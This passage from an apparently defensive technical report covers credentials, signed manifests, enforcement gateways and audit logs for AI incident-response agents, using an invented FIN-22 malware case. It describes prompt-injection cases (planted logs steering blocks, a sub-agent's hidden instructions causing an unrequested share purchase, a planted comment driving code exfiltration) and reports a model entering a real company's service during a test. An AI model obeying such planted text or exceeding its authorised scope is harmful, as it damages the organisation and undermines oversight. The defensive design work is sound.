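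*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes four ways to withdraw this kind of credential: give it a very short life, require recent evidence that it is still valid, check an outside record such as a list of cancelled tokens, or split the authority into parts that the holder must collect afresh. The outside record is fairly easy to keep with a single gateway, which already counts uses and can store cancellations in the same place. This gets harder with more gateways, because each one has to receive the cancellation.

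Even an online check leaves a delay before cancellation takes full effect. Parkinson and colleagues point out that services may cache tokens and that requests already in progress will finish under the cancelled credential. Cancellation also does not undo earlier actions, so if the agent has already blocked the monitoring server, someone still has to remove the block.

### Narrowing a token without its issuer

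Response agents often delegate work. For example, the main agent might have a sub-agent search FIN-22's logs for the first connection to 203.0.113.7 while it decides what to do. The sub-agent needs less access than the main agent, but with an ordinary token the main agent must either share all its access or ask the token service for a narrower token. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) proposes that each agent hold only the access its current subtask needs, which would require many such requests.

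Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced, let the holder narrow a token without contacting the issuer. They use the keyed hash HMAC in a chain. The issuer has a secret root key K and gives the token an identifier, id. It computes

s₀ = HMAC(K, id),

and for each restriction rᵢ,

sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, rᵢ).

Each result becomes the key for the next step. The finished token contains the identifier, the readable list of restrictions and only the last result, which serves as its signature.

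In the FIN-22 incident, the chain could look like this:

| Who acts | Text added | New signature |
|---|---|---|
| Token service | Identifier of the token | s₀ = HMAC(K, id) |
| Token service | r₁: read logs from finance machines | s₁ = HMAC(s₀, r₁) |
| Token service | r₂: before 14:15 | s₂ = HMAC(s₁, r₂) |
| Main agent | r₃: FIN-22 only | s₃ = HMAC(s₂, r₃) |

The main agent holds s₂, so it can compute s₃ without knowing K. It gives the sub-agent the identifier, the three restrictions and s₃, but keeps s₂. To remove r₃, the sub-agent would have to present s₂, but there is no practical way to recover s₂ from s₃ because s₂ was the HMAC key used to compute it. The sub-agent can still add a fourth restriction, using s₃ as the key, and pass the narrower token to a helper.

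To check a token, the gateway recomputes the chain from K. The result will not match the signature if someone has removed, edited or reordered a restriction. The gateway then tests the request against every restriction, and all of them must hold. A sub-agent that adds "any machine" gains no extra access, because "FIN-22 only" still applies. When a token contains several expiry times, the earliest one counts (Madden, 2024). *Macaroons Escalated Quickly*, an article from the cloud company Fly.io, includes a nine-line Python function that verifies the chain.

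A restriction can also require proof from another service, which lets the SOC cancel tokens. For example, a token might require proof from a session service that the session is still open. Whoever adds this restriction creates a new key and includes two encrypted copies of it, one for the session service to decrypt and one for the gateway. The agent sends the first copy to the session service. If the session is open, the service uses the key to create a second macaroon, valid for perhaps thirty seconds. The gateway decrypts its own copy of the key and uses it to check the second macaroon. When an analyst closes the session, the service stops issuing these proofs and the original token soon becomes useless.

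Verifying a macaroon requires K, so any component that can check one can also create one with no restrictions. Signed tokens don't have this weakness. It adds little risk in the FIN-22 design, because an intruder in the gateway could already use the vendors' permissions directly. It would matter more if many services had to check the same tokens, and Birgisson and colleagues outline a public-key version for that case.

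A basic macaroon is also a bearer token, although Madden notes that a restriction can name the holder's key. Adoption has been slow. Macaroons are "more talked about than implemented", according to the Fly.io article, and Madden lists the lack of a formal standard among the reasons not to use them. The identity company Okta says no major identity provider supports them natively.

Narrowing a sub-agent's token does not stop it from misleading the agent it reports to. Okta describes a demonstration in which a financial assistant asked a research agent for market news. The research agent returned a normal summary with hidden instructions, and the assistant bought ten shares without telling the user. The assistant made the purchase with its own authority, so a narrower token for the research agent would not have prevented it, although Okta recommends narrower tokens as part of the remedy.

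### Keeping the secret away from the agent

An agent that can read a credential might reveal it by including it in a report, sending it to a tool or repeating it in response to planted text. Jin and colleagues argue that an agent should be able to use a secret without seeing it, and built a prototype in which a trusted local program, called a broker, holds the secrets.

The agent opens a session with the broker, which identifies the connecting program through the operating system. The agent then requests a capability, such as running one kind of command on one server. If the policy allows it, the broker returns a handle, a reference that works only in that session and on that connection. When the agent uses the handle, the broker checks that it belongs to the session, that it has not expired or exceeded its permitted number of uses, and that the request does not repeat an earlier one. The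 broker then inserts the real key and carries out the action itself. Because the broker looks up the handle on every request, cancelling a handle takes effect immediately.

The broker also restricts what the agent may do with the secret. For a web request, it checks the method, destination, path and size, and compares the body with a fixed format. Over SSH, a standard protocol for running commands on another machine, it permits only an approved command with a limited number of arguments. It also compares the server's key with the one it expects, so that an attacker cannot redirect the connection. The enforcement gateway in the FIN-22 design does much the same job for firewall credentials.

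Jin and colleagues compared the broker with two systems that gave the agent its secrets directly. When prompts asked the agent to reveal a web service's key, those two systems leaked it in every trial, and the broker never did. This follows almost directly from the broker's design, because the agent never receives the key. None of the systems leaked SSH secrets.

The other security test was less informative. Its prompts tried to make the agents use their credentials on the wrong destination or for a forbidden command, but none of the systems did so, including the baselines. The test therefore couldn't show whether the broker's restrictions reduce this kind of misuse. All legitimate requests succeeded. In a separate speed test, the broker added a median of 0.149 milliseconds to a web request and 0.208 milliseconds to an SSH command, so the delay is unlikely to matter to a SOC.

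The design assumes the attacker does not have full administrator control of the computer running the broker. An organisation should therefore not run the broker on FIN-22 or any other machine the agent may have to investigate.

### Reducing access after an attack

A token's limits reflect what the SOC knew when it issued the token. If the agent later shows signs of manipulation, the SOC may want to reduce its access while the session continues. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reduces access automatically. The system divides an agent's tools into five risk levels: read-only, write, execute, network and destructive. At the start of a session, it issues a signed token for each available tool. By default, each token lasts 600 seconds and allows 50 calls.

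The system also filters incoming text and checks proposed actions with rules and a second language model. When it confirms an attack, it restores an earlier state and removes the agent's access to the riskiest level of tools. Each further detection removes the next level, until the agent can only read. After five safe actions in a row, the agent regains one level.

Lin and colleagues tested the system on 200 tasks from a safety benchmark with simulated tools. The tests covered one model in two modes, three agent designs and five kinds of attack, plus runs without an attack. The table gives the results for the simplest agent design with the model in its ordinary mode. It also includes a simpler defence that only adds a safety policy to the agent's instructions.

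| Measure | No protection | Safety policy in the instructions | SafeHarness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe behaviour, all runs | 51.2% | 40.7% | 28.7% |
| Successful attacks | 49.2% | 38.7% | 26.4% |
| Tasks completed safely under attack | 45.6% | 55.7% | 67.5% |

SafeHarness did better on every measure, but more than a quarter of the attacks still succeeded. The written policy alone accounted for nearly half of the reduction in unsafe behaviour. In a design where a second agent reviews each action, SafeHarness also reduced the share of tasks that received a meaningful response, from 86.5% to 77.9%.

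These figures describe the whole system, since the researchers did not test the tokens alone. The limit of 50 calls probably had no effect in the simplest design, where the agent took at most five steps per task. The limit is also loose, allowing up to 800 calls in ten minutes across the 16 tools. Each token names a tool but not a target, so a response agent with such a token for "block address" could block the monitoring server on its first call.

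Reducing access automatically also carries a risk for a SOC. The malware on FIN-22 could write an obvious injection attempt into the logs just to trigger detection. Blocking an address would probably count as a network or destructive action, so the agent might lose that ability when it most needed to contain the malware. An attacker could then wait for five harmless log searches to restore one level of access. It would be safer to send further blocks to an analyst after a detection, and to let only an analyst restore the agent's access.

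### When the incident outgrows the token

A precise token is easy to write for a known action, but at the start of an investigation nobody knows which actions will be needed. The signals from FIN-22 may lead to a second infected workstation, then to a stolen account, then to a file server. An agent with access only to FIN-22 will have to stop at each step, but giving it access to everything it might need comes close to restoring the standing key that the token was supposed to replace.

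Asking a person to approve each extension does not fully solve this, because people tend to say yes. Parkinson and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Leaving the choice to the agent is unreliable too. They also cite a separate study in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more access than necessary in over 30% of cases.

Elastic least privilege, proposed in October 2026, lets an agent's access grow and shrink within fixed limits. The agent always has a small baseline of access. Its owner also sets an envelope, the most access the agent may obtain without a policy change. The organisation's security team sets a ceiling above both, which forbids certain actions and combinations altogether. For the FIN-22 agent, the baseline might be reading alerts, and the envelope might add blocking outside addresses and isolating finance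 workstations. The ceiling would forbid any block on the monitoring server.

Access above the baseline comes as a lease that expires automatically. More powerful access has a shorter maximum lease. In the paper's example, reading has a weight of 1 and may last 60 minutes, while writing has a weight of 3 and may last 20. The agent also pays for its leases from a budget that refills over time. The cost per minute is

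ρ = s × Σ(h × w),

where w is the weight of each lease and h increases when the agent has made many recent requests. The factor s depends on how close the session is to a forbidden combination. If φ is the share of that combination already present, then s = 1/(1 − φ).

Under the paper's ceiling, a session cannot combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something. With one of the three present, s is 1.5. With two, s is 3, and the system refuses any request that would add the third. A coding agent that has read public comments, which count as untrusted input, would use 1.5 units of its budget a minute to read a repository's code. Reading and writing the code would use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. The agent can see these rates and return access early to save its budget.

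The three properties stay with the session after the access ends. An agent that has read private code may still have it in its context when the lease expires, and could leak it as soon as it gained a way to publish. The system therefore keeps treating the session as containing sensitive data until the agent's context is discarded.

Parkinson and colleagues illustrate this with a short simulation. A planted comment tells a coding agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent requests one private repository a minute, and the rising price stops it after eight. When it tries to publish, the ceiling blocks it. The budget then runs out and the agent loses access to all eight repositories. It tries to publish again fifteen minutes later, but the ceiling still blocks it because the session has already handled private data. The researchers chose the parameters to make the mechanism visible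 and say the simulation is not evidence of how well it would work in practice. Nobody has yet shown that agents will choose cheaper access when they see the prices.

The paper's ceiling would cause a serious problem for response agents, which read text that attackers write, use logs that contain passwords and personal data, and have to change the network. An agent could therefore reach the forbidden combination in almost any incident, and the system would refuse the block on 203.0.113.7. The paper acknowledges that the rule can stop legitimate work and suggests two ways around it. The owner can approve a single exception, or a trusted component can pass cleaned-up information to a separate session. For the FIN-22 agent, the second option would amount to the six agencies' split between Reader and Actuator, and planted text could still influence the address that the Reader passed on.

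Malware could also lead the agent to use up its budget on useless requests, leaving it unable to isolate FIN-22. Parkinson and colleagues class this as an attack on availability and not as a safety failure, which is reasonable for a coding assistant. But stopping a response agent from acting may be the attacker's goal, so the SOC should reserve part of the budget for containment or let an analyst take over.

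Like the gateway, the component that issues access has to be the only route to the network. If a tool keeps its own key in a configuration file, as *Ring-0 by Default* describes, the system won't count that access and can't withdraw it. Even a brief lease can allow serious harm. The researchers advise that irreversible actions should either require approval each time or be subject to the ceiling.

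### Finding access the agent does not need

To set a baseline and an envelope, the SOC needs evidence about what different tasks require. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get this evidence for agent skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and scripts. One real skill was meant to keep a local record of a person's working sessions and draw a chart, but it also included instructions to send the report to an outside Telegram account and to collect network settings and command history.

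The same action can be proper in one task and excessive in another. A skill needs to send a report to a colleague when the user asks for that, but not when the user only asks to see the report. Wu and colleagues therefore count an action as excessive when the user's request does not authorise it or when the agent could complete the task without it.

SkillScope first maps the steps in a skill's instructions and code and picks out suspicious actions. It then writes tasks that would lead the agent to each action and runs every task twice, once normally and once with the action removed. A language model judges whether the request authorised the action and whether the second run still achieved the user's goal.

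SkillScope found 95 of the 100 skills that people had labelled as having excessive actions, and wrongly flagged 6 of the 100 labelled as having none. It then identified excessive actions in 6,590 of 68,312 skills from public marketplaces, or nearly one in ten.

It can also rewrite a skill so that an excessive action runs only when the user's task calls for it. Across the cases it had detected, excessive actions ran 54 times after the rewrite, down from 472. All 249 legitimate test tasks still worked, compared with 144 when the researchers removed the actions instead. Part of this protection is a written instruction that the agent's model has to follow, and some of the remaining failures occurred because the agent missed it among the surrounding text.

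A SOC could use the same method on recorded incidents. For example, it could have the agent repeat the FIN-22 investigation in a test environment without permission to disable accounts, and remove that permission from the baseline if the agent still reached a good result. As with AARM's context checks, the SOC would first have to write a statement of the task to judge the results against. The next incident may also need permissions that past ones did not. The results are therefore more useful for choosing the baseline than for setting the envelope, and the gateway should enforce both.

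### Current practice

Microsoft's July 2026 guidance recommends a simpler version of the same approach. The agent keeps a minimal role, receives extra access for a limited time when a workflow needs it, and returns to the minimal role when the workflow ends. It should use separate roles or tools for gathering evidence and making changes, and high-impact actions such as deletion should require further approval. Like the six agencies, Microsoft advises rechecking permissions on every call.

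The guidance also describes how these arrangements fail. A team gives an agent a broad administrator role to get a pilot project working, then never reduces it. Several agents share one secret, so nobody can tell which of them acted or cancel access for just one. Temporary access without an automatic expiry becomes permanent. Microsoft recommends that organisations practise cancelling an agent's access as they test other features, including disabling its identity and reversing its changes. It also advises them to examine an agent's permissions together, because several reasonable roles can be dangerous in combination.

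Microsoft also tells organisations to limit access to specific resources, but its isolation permission is too coarse for that. A SOC that wants a credential for FIN-22 alone has to create the limit in its own gateway.

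## What does a signed manifest contain, and what does the signature prove?

A session token shows that its holder may make a request, and a manifest specifies what the SOC has allowed. A response agent needs two kinds of manifest. A role manifest is a standing file that states what a type of agent may read and request in any incident. An action manifest authorises specific actions on specific targets and covers either one session or a single action. People can spend days writing and reviewing a role manifest, which may then stay in force for months. Software has to produce an action manifest within seconds of the agent's proposal, and the manifest should expire within minutes.

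The two invented examples below are for the FIN-22 incident. They use JSON, a common text format that pairs names with values. The role manifest might look like this:

```
{
  "role": "outbound-signal-responder",
  "version": 7,
  "trigger": "regular outbound connections",
  "may_read": ["network flows", "process logs"],
  "max_queries": 20,
  "max_results_per_query": 100,
  "may_request": ["block_address", "isolate_host"],
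  "max_block_minutes": 60,
  "never_target": ["10.0.5.10"],
  "valid_until": "2027-03-31"
}
```

The action manifest is narrower:

```
{
  "serial": "004417",
  "session": "FIN-22 investigation",
  "agent": "soc-responder-1",
  "role_version": 7,
  "policy_version": 41,
  "action": "block_address",
  "target": "203.0.113.7",
  "duration_minutes": 60,
  "issued": "2026-11-10T14:00Z",
  "expires": "2026-11-10T14:15Z"
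}
```

The policy service checks the agent's proposal against the role manifest and its own current rules, and signs an action manifest only if both allow it. The gateway then has until 14:15 to start the block, which lasts an hour.

The SOC needs both the role manifest and the action manifests. If it had only the role manifest, a valid signature would cover an hour-long block on almost any address. With action manifests alone, the policy service could sign any action its rules allowed, and no single document would state what the agent is for.

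### A role manifest in working software

*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) describes a working system built around something very close to a role manifest. Each response agent consists of three data files: a manifest that sets its limits, a prompt that describes how to investigate, and a context file of facts about the network, such as trusted subnets and the services that machines normally use. The researchers wrote one agent to find malware contacting its operator and another to find stolen data leaving the network. Both run on the same software and can request the same action, a network block.

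The table lists the main fields of the manifest, with invented values for FIN-22.

| Field | What it controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which alerts start the agent | Regular outbound connections |
| Action catalogue | Which actions the agent's report may request | Network block |
| Required report fields | What the report must contain, and in what form | Attack confirmed (true or false), host, process, remote address and port |
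| Query budget | How many searches the agent may make | 20 |
| Result cap | How many records each search may return | 100 |

The software acts only on the agent's final report. It rejects a report that lacks a required field or requests an action outside the catalogue. If the agent reports that it has not confirmed an attack, the report is valid but the software takes no action.

The search limits also affect how the agent investigates, because when more records match than the result cap allows, it has to ask for totals instead of reading each record. In one trial it grouped connections by process, address and port, and found two streams of traffic to the same outside host. Port 9200 carried ordinary monitoring data, and port 8888 carried the malware's signals. The agent reported the address together with port 8888. The action manifest for FIN-22 names only an address, so it would be too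 broad if 203.0.113.7 also hosted a service the company needed.

Because an agent is only data, a reviewer can compare two versions and see what has changed. But the files are not signed. Barbieri and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot modify the manifests, and they list signed agent packages among their next priorities. A signature would need to cover all three files, because an intruder who could not change the manifest might still add 203.0.113.7 to the normal services in the context file. The agent would then probably take no action against the malware.

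The manifest also cannot express a time limit on a block, an exception for a particular role, or a requirement that several people review an action against shared infrastructure. An action manifest could include all three.

### Two proposals for signed manifests

Raftari proposes a signed scope manifest for tests of AI models' hacking abilities, in response to the 2026 incidents in which models entered real systems. It would list the authorised targets, prohibited destinations, permitted types of data, allowed actions and an expiry time. A component outside the model would then evaluate each proposed action a:

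Allow(a) = 1[a ∈ A] × 1[resource(a) ∈ W] × 1[risk(a) < τ] × 1[q is valid].

Each bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 if not. A is the set of permitted actions, W the list of permitted resources, τ a limit on risk, and q a current authorisation. One zero is enough to refuse the action. This is useful because the risk score is the hardest part to make reliable. If planted text caused a model to give a low risk score to a block on 10.0.5.10, the block would still fail because that address is not in W.

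The design suits a test better than an incident, because testers know their targets before they start, while a response agent discovers them as it works. A SOC can write the prohibited targets into the role manifest in advance, but usually has to leave the authorised ones to the action manifest. Raftari has not tested the proposal. One of the paper's hypotheses is that enforced limits will lead to fewer unauthorised actions than written instructions alone.

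*Clawed and Dangerous* sketches a manifest for a tool that reads and writes files on an agent's behalf. The manifest lists the publisher and version, the format of each input, the permissions each operation needs, and the folder the tool may use. The permission grant lasts an hour and covers 100 uses, and anything beyond the stated scope needs the user's approval. The paper presents the manifest as an illustration, not a specification, and says it needs security analysis and testing before deployment.

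In that sketch, the tool's publisher signs the manifest, which helps an organisation detect a counterfeit or altered tool. But the company that makes a firewall tool does not decide whether the SOC blocks 203.0.113.7, so the SOC still needs its own signature.

There is little evidence yet about how much manifests help. *Clawed and Dangerous* examined ten security benchmarks for AI agents and found that none measured whether an agent exceeded its declared scope, because none included a permission manifest.

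### How CACAO signs a playbook

Signed instructions for incident response are older than response agents. Organisations share playbooks, and a recipient needs to know who wrote one and whether anybody has changed it. *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0*, which the industry standards body OASIS published in November 2023, defines a common JSON format for them. A CACAO playbook contains the response steps, their targets and the systems that carry them out. It also has fields for the version, the period of validity and whether the creator has revoked it. Only the creator may issue a new version or revoke the playbook, and revocation is permanent.

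The signer follows these steps:

1. Temporarily remove any existing signatures.
2. Add a signature object that names the algorithms and identifies the public key, but leave the signature value out.
3. Put the whole playbook, including this object, into a standard form.
4. Hash the result, for example with SHA-256.
5. Sign the hash with the private key.
6. Add the signature value to the object and restore the earlier signatures.

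To verify the playbook, the recipient takes out the signature value, puts the rest into the standard form, hashes it and checks the signature with the public key. The signature also covers the details in the signature object, so an attacker cannot change the named algorithm or expiry date without invalidating the signature. The signer can embed the signature in the playbook or send it separately as a detached signature. The signature must identify the playbook and version it belongs to.

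The standard form is necessary because JSON allows several ways to write the same data. These two lines mean the same thing:

`{"target": "203.0.113.7", "action": "block_address"}`

`{"action":"block_address","target":"203.0.113.7"}`

Their hashes differ, so a harmless change of order would make a genuine signature fail. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (Erdtman, Jordan and Rundgren, 2020) defines the form that CACAO uses, with the names sorted and optional spaces removed. Applying it turns the first line into the second. The European standards body ETSI had the same problem with JSON signatures, and its *Adding JSS signature* proposes CACAO's signing method as a more reliable option. The UN's telecommunications agency approved that signing method as a separate standard, ITU-T's *X.590* (2023).

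Faulty software can still undermine the signature. A draft from ITU-T (2023) gives the example of a payment record in which the amount and currency form a nested group. If a program wrongly emptied the group while producing the standard form, the hash would not cover the amount, and an attacker could change it freely. The attack works only if signer and recipient have the same fault, which could happen if a SOC used the same software library in its policy service and its gateway. The SOC should therefore test the gateway with manifests deliberately altered after signing.

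### What CACAO and OpenC2 leave to the SOC

CACAO makes signature support optional, so a product can conform to the standard without being able to verify signatures. The standard also allows a playbook to carry the public key or certificate for its own signature. An attacker could rewrite a playbook, sign it with a new key and include the matching public key, and the signature would verify. OASIS therefore warns implementers to confirm that an included certificate belongs to the claimed signer. For a response agent, it is simpler to have the gateway accept only keys that the SOC has already installed.

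A playbook can also contain variables, whose values may change while it runs or come from the system that starts it. If a signed playbook contains the instruction "block the address in this variable", its signature remains valid whether the value is 203.0.113.7 or 10.0.5.10. In this respect a CACAO playbook is closer to a role manifest than to an action manifest, and the SOC still needs something that fixes the target.

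Most shared playbooks need changes before they work in another organisation. An organisation that modifies a playbook and republishes it must give it a new identifier and becomes its creator. The original signature is not valid for the modified version, so a SOC that adapts a vendor's playbook has to review the result and sign it itself.

OASIS also develops OpenC2, a standard language for commands to security products, which is closer to an action manifest. A command pairs an action with a target and can add details such as a duration. The May 2024 draft of version 2.0 has a fixed list of 20 actions, including "deny" and "contain", but vendors can add target types. One target type describes a connection by its addresses, ports and protocol, so a command could deny traffic to 203.0.113.7 on port 8888 and leave other traffic alone.

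Some of OpenC2's defaults are risky for a response agent. A command with no start time, stop time or duration takes effect immediately and never ends. If a command does not specify which function should carry it out, every function on the device that supports the command will do so. An action manifest should therefore require these fields, so that leaving one out causes a refusal.

OpenC2 messages should carry signatures unless another mechanism protects them, and signed JSON messages must use X.590. The specification does not explain how a recipient should find and validate the right public key. It also assumes that somebody has already decided the action is warranted, and that both sides have proved their identity and have authority to act, although establishing these things takes most of the effort for a response agent.

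### Checking an action manifest

An enforcement gateway needs to run more checks than either standard prescribes. The sequence below adds the other controls in the FIN-22 design to CACAO's verification steps. If any check fails, the gateway refuses the request and logs the reason.

| Step | What the gateway does | Attack it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Standard form | Reads the manifest, rejects duplicate field names and puts the rest into standard form | Including two "target" fields, so that one program checks the first and another acts on the second |
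| 2. Hash | Computes the hash of the standard form | Changing 203.0.113.7 to 10.0.5.10 after the policy service has signed |
| 3. Signature | Checks the signature against that hash with the policy service's public key, which it already holds | Writing a new manifest and computing a matching hash |
| 4. Expiry | Compares the expiry time with its own clock | Using the manifest next month, when the address may belong to a supplier |
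| 5. Serial number | Refuses a number it has already used | Sending the manifest again to restore a block that an analyst has just removed |
| 6. Policy version | Checks that the manifest reflects the current policy | Using a manifest from before the SOC added the target to its protected list |
| 7. Session token | Compares the hash with the one in the token | Combining the FIN-22 token with a manifest copied from another session |
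| 8. Request | Compares the requested action and target with the manifest | Presenting a manifest for 203.0.113.7 while asking to block 10.0.5.10 |

The policy service has to sign the manifest before the token service issues the token, because the token contains the manifest's hash. Once the checks have passed, the gateway must act on the values it has just verified. If it reopened the file to look up the target, an intruder could have replaced the file since the checks.

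Serial numbers prevent the replay of a captured manifest, but the check has to allow for the FIN-22 token's two retries. If the firewall does not respond, the gateway should mark the serial number as pending rather than used, so that the agent can still retry. It should then find out whether the firewall added the rule, and allow another attempt only if the rule was not added. The gateway can delete a number soon after the manifest expires, because the expiry check will then reject the manifest. Several gateways would need to share one record of serial numbers, as they would for the token's use limit.

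The expiry check depends on an accurate clock. A gateway whose clock was 20 minutes fast would refuse every new manifest valid for 15 minutes, and one whose clock was slow would accept expired ones. An attacker who could change the time could stop the agent from acting or extend the life of a stolen manifest.

The policy check can cause delays if the gateway requires an exact version match, because every policy change then invalidates all outstanding manifests, even if it only adds a new type of alert. The SOC could instead set a minimum acceptable version and raise it whenever a change removes a permission. This is quicker in a busy incident, but somebody has to recognise which changes remove permissions.

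Old role manifests need similar care. Suppose version 5 allowed the agent to disable accounts and the SOC removed that power in version 6. An intruder could put the version 5 file back, and its signature would still verify. Under CACAO, recipients should treat the version with the latest modification time as current, but a system that has only the old file cannot detect that a newer one exists. The policy service should store the highest version it has accepted in a place the intruder cannot change, and refuse anything lower.

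### What the signature does not prove

A valid signature establishes the manifest's origin and integrity, but the evidence behind the manifest may still be false.

Suppose the malware on FIN-22 plants false log entries that implicate 198.51.100.20, which belongs to the company's payroll provider. The agent proposes blocking the address. The role manifest allows it to block outside addresses, and nobody has put the payroll provider on the protected list, so the policy service signs the action manifest. All eight checks pass, and the company cannot reach its payroll provider for an hour. The cryptography correctly delivered the decision unchanged, but the decision was wrong. The one-hour limit and the restriction to a single address reduce the damage.

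A signature on the agent's report could show which agent produced it and that nobody altered it later, which would be useful in an investigation. It would not make the report's conclusions more reliable. In PocketAgents, the field that confirms an attack contains the model's own judgement.

The signature also doesn't prove that a manifest's dates are correct. CACAO lets a playbook's creator use whatever creation time seems most appropriate, and the signature shows only that the signer included that time. A signed manifest also doesn't show that the gateway carried out the action, which requires a separate record from the gateway or the firewall.

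### When a name points to a different machine

A manifest can also become wrong after signing even if nobody changes it. Suppose an analyst confirms malware on the finance workstation, and the policy service signs a manifest to isolate it by name, "FIN-22". At 14:00, the company's name service, which translates machine names into network addresses, lists FIN-22 at 10.0.8.22. At 14:06, an attacker with access to the name service changes the entry to 10.0.5.10, the monitoring server's address. At 14:07, the gateway checks the manifest, looks up the name and isolates the monitoring server.

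Every check passes, because the signature is valid, the manifest is current and the requested target, "FIN-22", exactly matches the authorised one. If the policy service compared only the name with its list of protected targets, that check would have passed too. This can happen without an attack, for example if a technician replaces the workstation and gives its name to the new machine. The gateway would then isolate a clean computer and leave the infected one connected.

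Identifying the target by something that stays with the machine is safer. An OpenC2 command can name a device by its hostname or by its identifier in an inventory system. The manifest could contain the inventory identifier and keep the hostname only for human readers. The SOC would then have to protect the inventory too, since anyone who can edit it can cause the same mistake.

The gateway should also compare the final address with the protected list just before it acts and then use that address without looking it up again. This would have protected the monitoring server in the example, but not a workstation that was not on the list.

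Other kinds of target have the same weakness. An attacker can put a different file at the path named in a manifest. A hash of the contents identifies a specific file, and OpenC2 accepts hashes for this purpose. External addresses also get reassigned, which is another reason to limit how long a block lasts.

Ambiguous names contributed to some of the 2026 incidents. Raftari describes a test in which a fictional target had the same name as a real company, and Google's Gemini guessed a password and entered the real company's service. Raftari recommends checking the names of test targets against real systems before a test begins. A SOC could similarly refuse to sign a manifest when a name in it matches more than one machine in the SOC's inventory.

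### Who should sign

The person who writes a role manifest, the person who approves it and the system that carries out actions should each have a different key. If they shared one, anyone who stole it could do all three jobs, and the signatures would not show who did what.

For the FIN-22 agent, a security engineer could write and sign the role manifest, and the head of the SOC could review and countersign it. ITU-T's draft gives the example of a house sale, in which the buyer signs the record and a notary then signs both the record and the buyer's signature. Any later change to the record or to the order of the signatures would invalidate the notary's signature. A countersignature on the role manifest would likewise show that the head of the SOC signed the engineer's exact version after the engineer did. Two independent signatures would show that both signed the same content, but not in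 which order.

The system that loads the role manifest has to require both signatures. The engineer signed before the countersignature existed, so an attacker can delete the countersignature and the engineer's signature will still verify. A program that accepted any valid signature would then load a manifest that nobody had approved.

People cannot sign every action manifest if the agent is to respond within seconds. Raftari argues that accountability requires named people to set the limits, review exceptions and answer for foreseeable effects, but not to approve every routine action manually. In the FIN-22 design, people would sign the role manifest, and the policy service would sign routine action manifests within its limits. A severe action could also need a person's signature.

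The gateway, as well as the policy service, should check each request against the role manifest. If only the policy service did so, an intruder who controlled that service could skip the check and sign an action manifest to disable every account in the finance department. With the gateway's check, the intruder could still sign harmful blocks and isolations, but the gateway would refuse to disable accounts because version 7 of the role manifest does not include that action.

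The gateway holds only the public keys for manifests. It can have its own private key to sign records of what it has done, but other components should not accept a manifest signed with that key. An intruder who misused the vendors' permissions from inside the gateway then couldn't make the changes look authorised, and investigators could search for changes that have no matching manifest.

The two kinds of manifest may also need different signature algorithms. OASIS recommends algorithms that should resist quantum computers and lists several based on hash functions. A key for one of these, LMS, can sign only a fixed number of messages, 2ʰ for a key of height h. The smallest key listed has a height of 5 and can sign 32 messages, which may be enough for a role manifest that changes a few times a year. A policy service that signed 100 action manifests a day would use it up within a day. The largest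 has a height of 25 and can sign about 33.5 million. The signer must also keep track of which parts of the key it has used, because using one twice can let an attacker forge signatures. A policy service restored from an old backup could reuse a part without detecting it.

Separate keys add little protection if one administrator can use them all. Raftari accepts that people in a small team may hold more than one role, as long as their duties are explicit. A small SOC could let the same person run the policy service and the gateway, but it should have a second person approve changes to the role manifest. Otherwise one person could give the agent a new power without anyone else having to see the change.

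## What can a tamper-evident log show after the event?

A wrong decision can pass all eight of the gateway's checks, as in the payroll provider example. When payments start to fail, an analyst has to work out what the agent did, what evidence it acted on and which rule allowed the action. The intruder who planted that evidence has reason to change the records before the analyst reads them. A tamper-evident log lets a checker detect whether someone has altered, removed or reordered its entries.

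### What each entry should contain

A log entry that reads only "address blocked" would be of little use. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes between whether an action appears in the log and whether the entry has enough detail to reconstruct it. If a log records a database query but omits its arguments and results, the query appears in the log but can't be reconstructed from it.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype that records eight groups of fields for each action, from the model's proposal to the software versions in use. The table adapts this list to the block on 203.0.113.7 and adds the manifest and token from the FIN-22 design.

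| Field | Example | What it helps an analyst establish |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence consulted | Hashes of the log records the agent retrieved | Whether planted text could have influenced the agent |
| Proposal | Block 203.0.113.7 for 60 minutes | What the model asked for |
| Manifest | Hash of action manifest 004417 | What the policy service authorised |
| Token | The token's identifier | Which credential to cancel |
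| Decision | Allowed, policy version 41, role version 7 | Which rules applied |
| Approval | None required | Whether a person agreed, and who |
| Command | The exact rule sent to the firewall | Whether the action matched the proposal |
| Result | Rule 318 added at 14:01 | What to undo |

The entry should hold the token's identifier and never the token itself, or anyone who could read the log could steal credentials from it.

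The log must also record refusals. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that logs every permitted and refused request with a short reason code. In the FIN-22 design, the policy service would refuse a block on 10.0.5.10 before the gateway received any request, so the policy service has to send the refusal to the log service itself. The entry would have no manifest or token, because the policy service did not authorise the block.

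Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's raw reasoning out of the log. It varies between models, can contain private information, and some providers' contracts may forbid customers from logging it. A SOC can still keep the agent's stated reasons for a proposal, provided analysts look for evidence elsewhere.

Even without the reasoning, the full text of each action can include passwords and personal data. The prototype therefore encrypts that text and stores it separately, and the protected log holds only its hash. Each action has its own key, so an auditor who needs three actions out of a thousand can receive three keys. Kodathala's gateway uses a similar separation and erases the encrypted text after a set period, but keeps the log entry. The log can still be verified because the hashes never covered the encrypted text directly.

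The EU AI Act requires companies to keep the automatic logs of high-risk AI systems for at least six months, according to *No Decision Without a Record* (2026). Whether a response agent counts as high-risk depends on its use. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that the Act requires automatic recording but does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent, so the SOC has to decide which ones to keep before an incident.

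### A chain of four entries

A hash chain links each entry to the one before it. The log service computes

h(i) = H(entry i ‖ h(i−1)),

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256 and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Each hash therefore depends on every earlier entry. The table shows a chain for the FIN-22 incident, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Content | Original hash | Hash after a full rewrite |
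|---|---|---|---|
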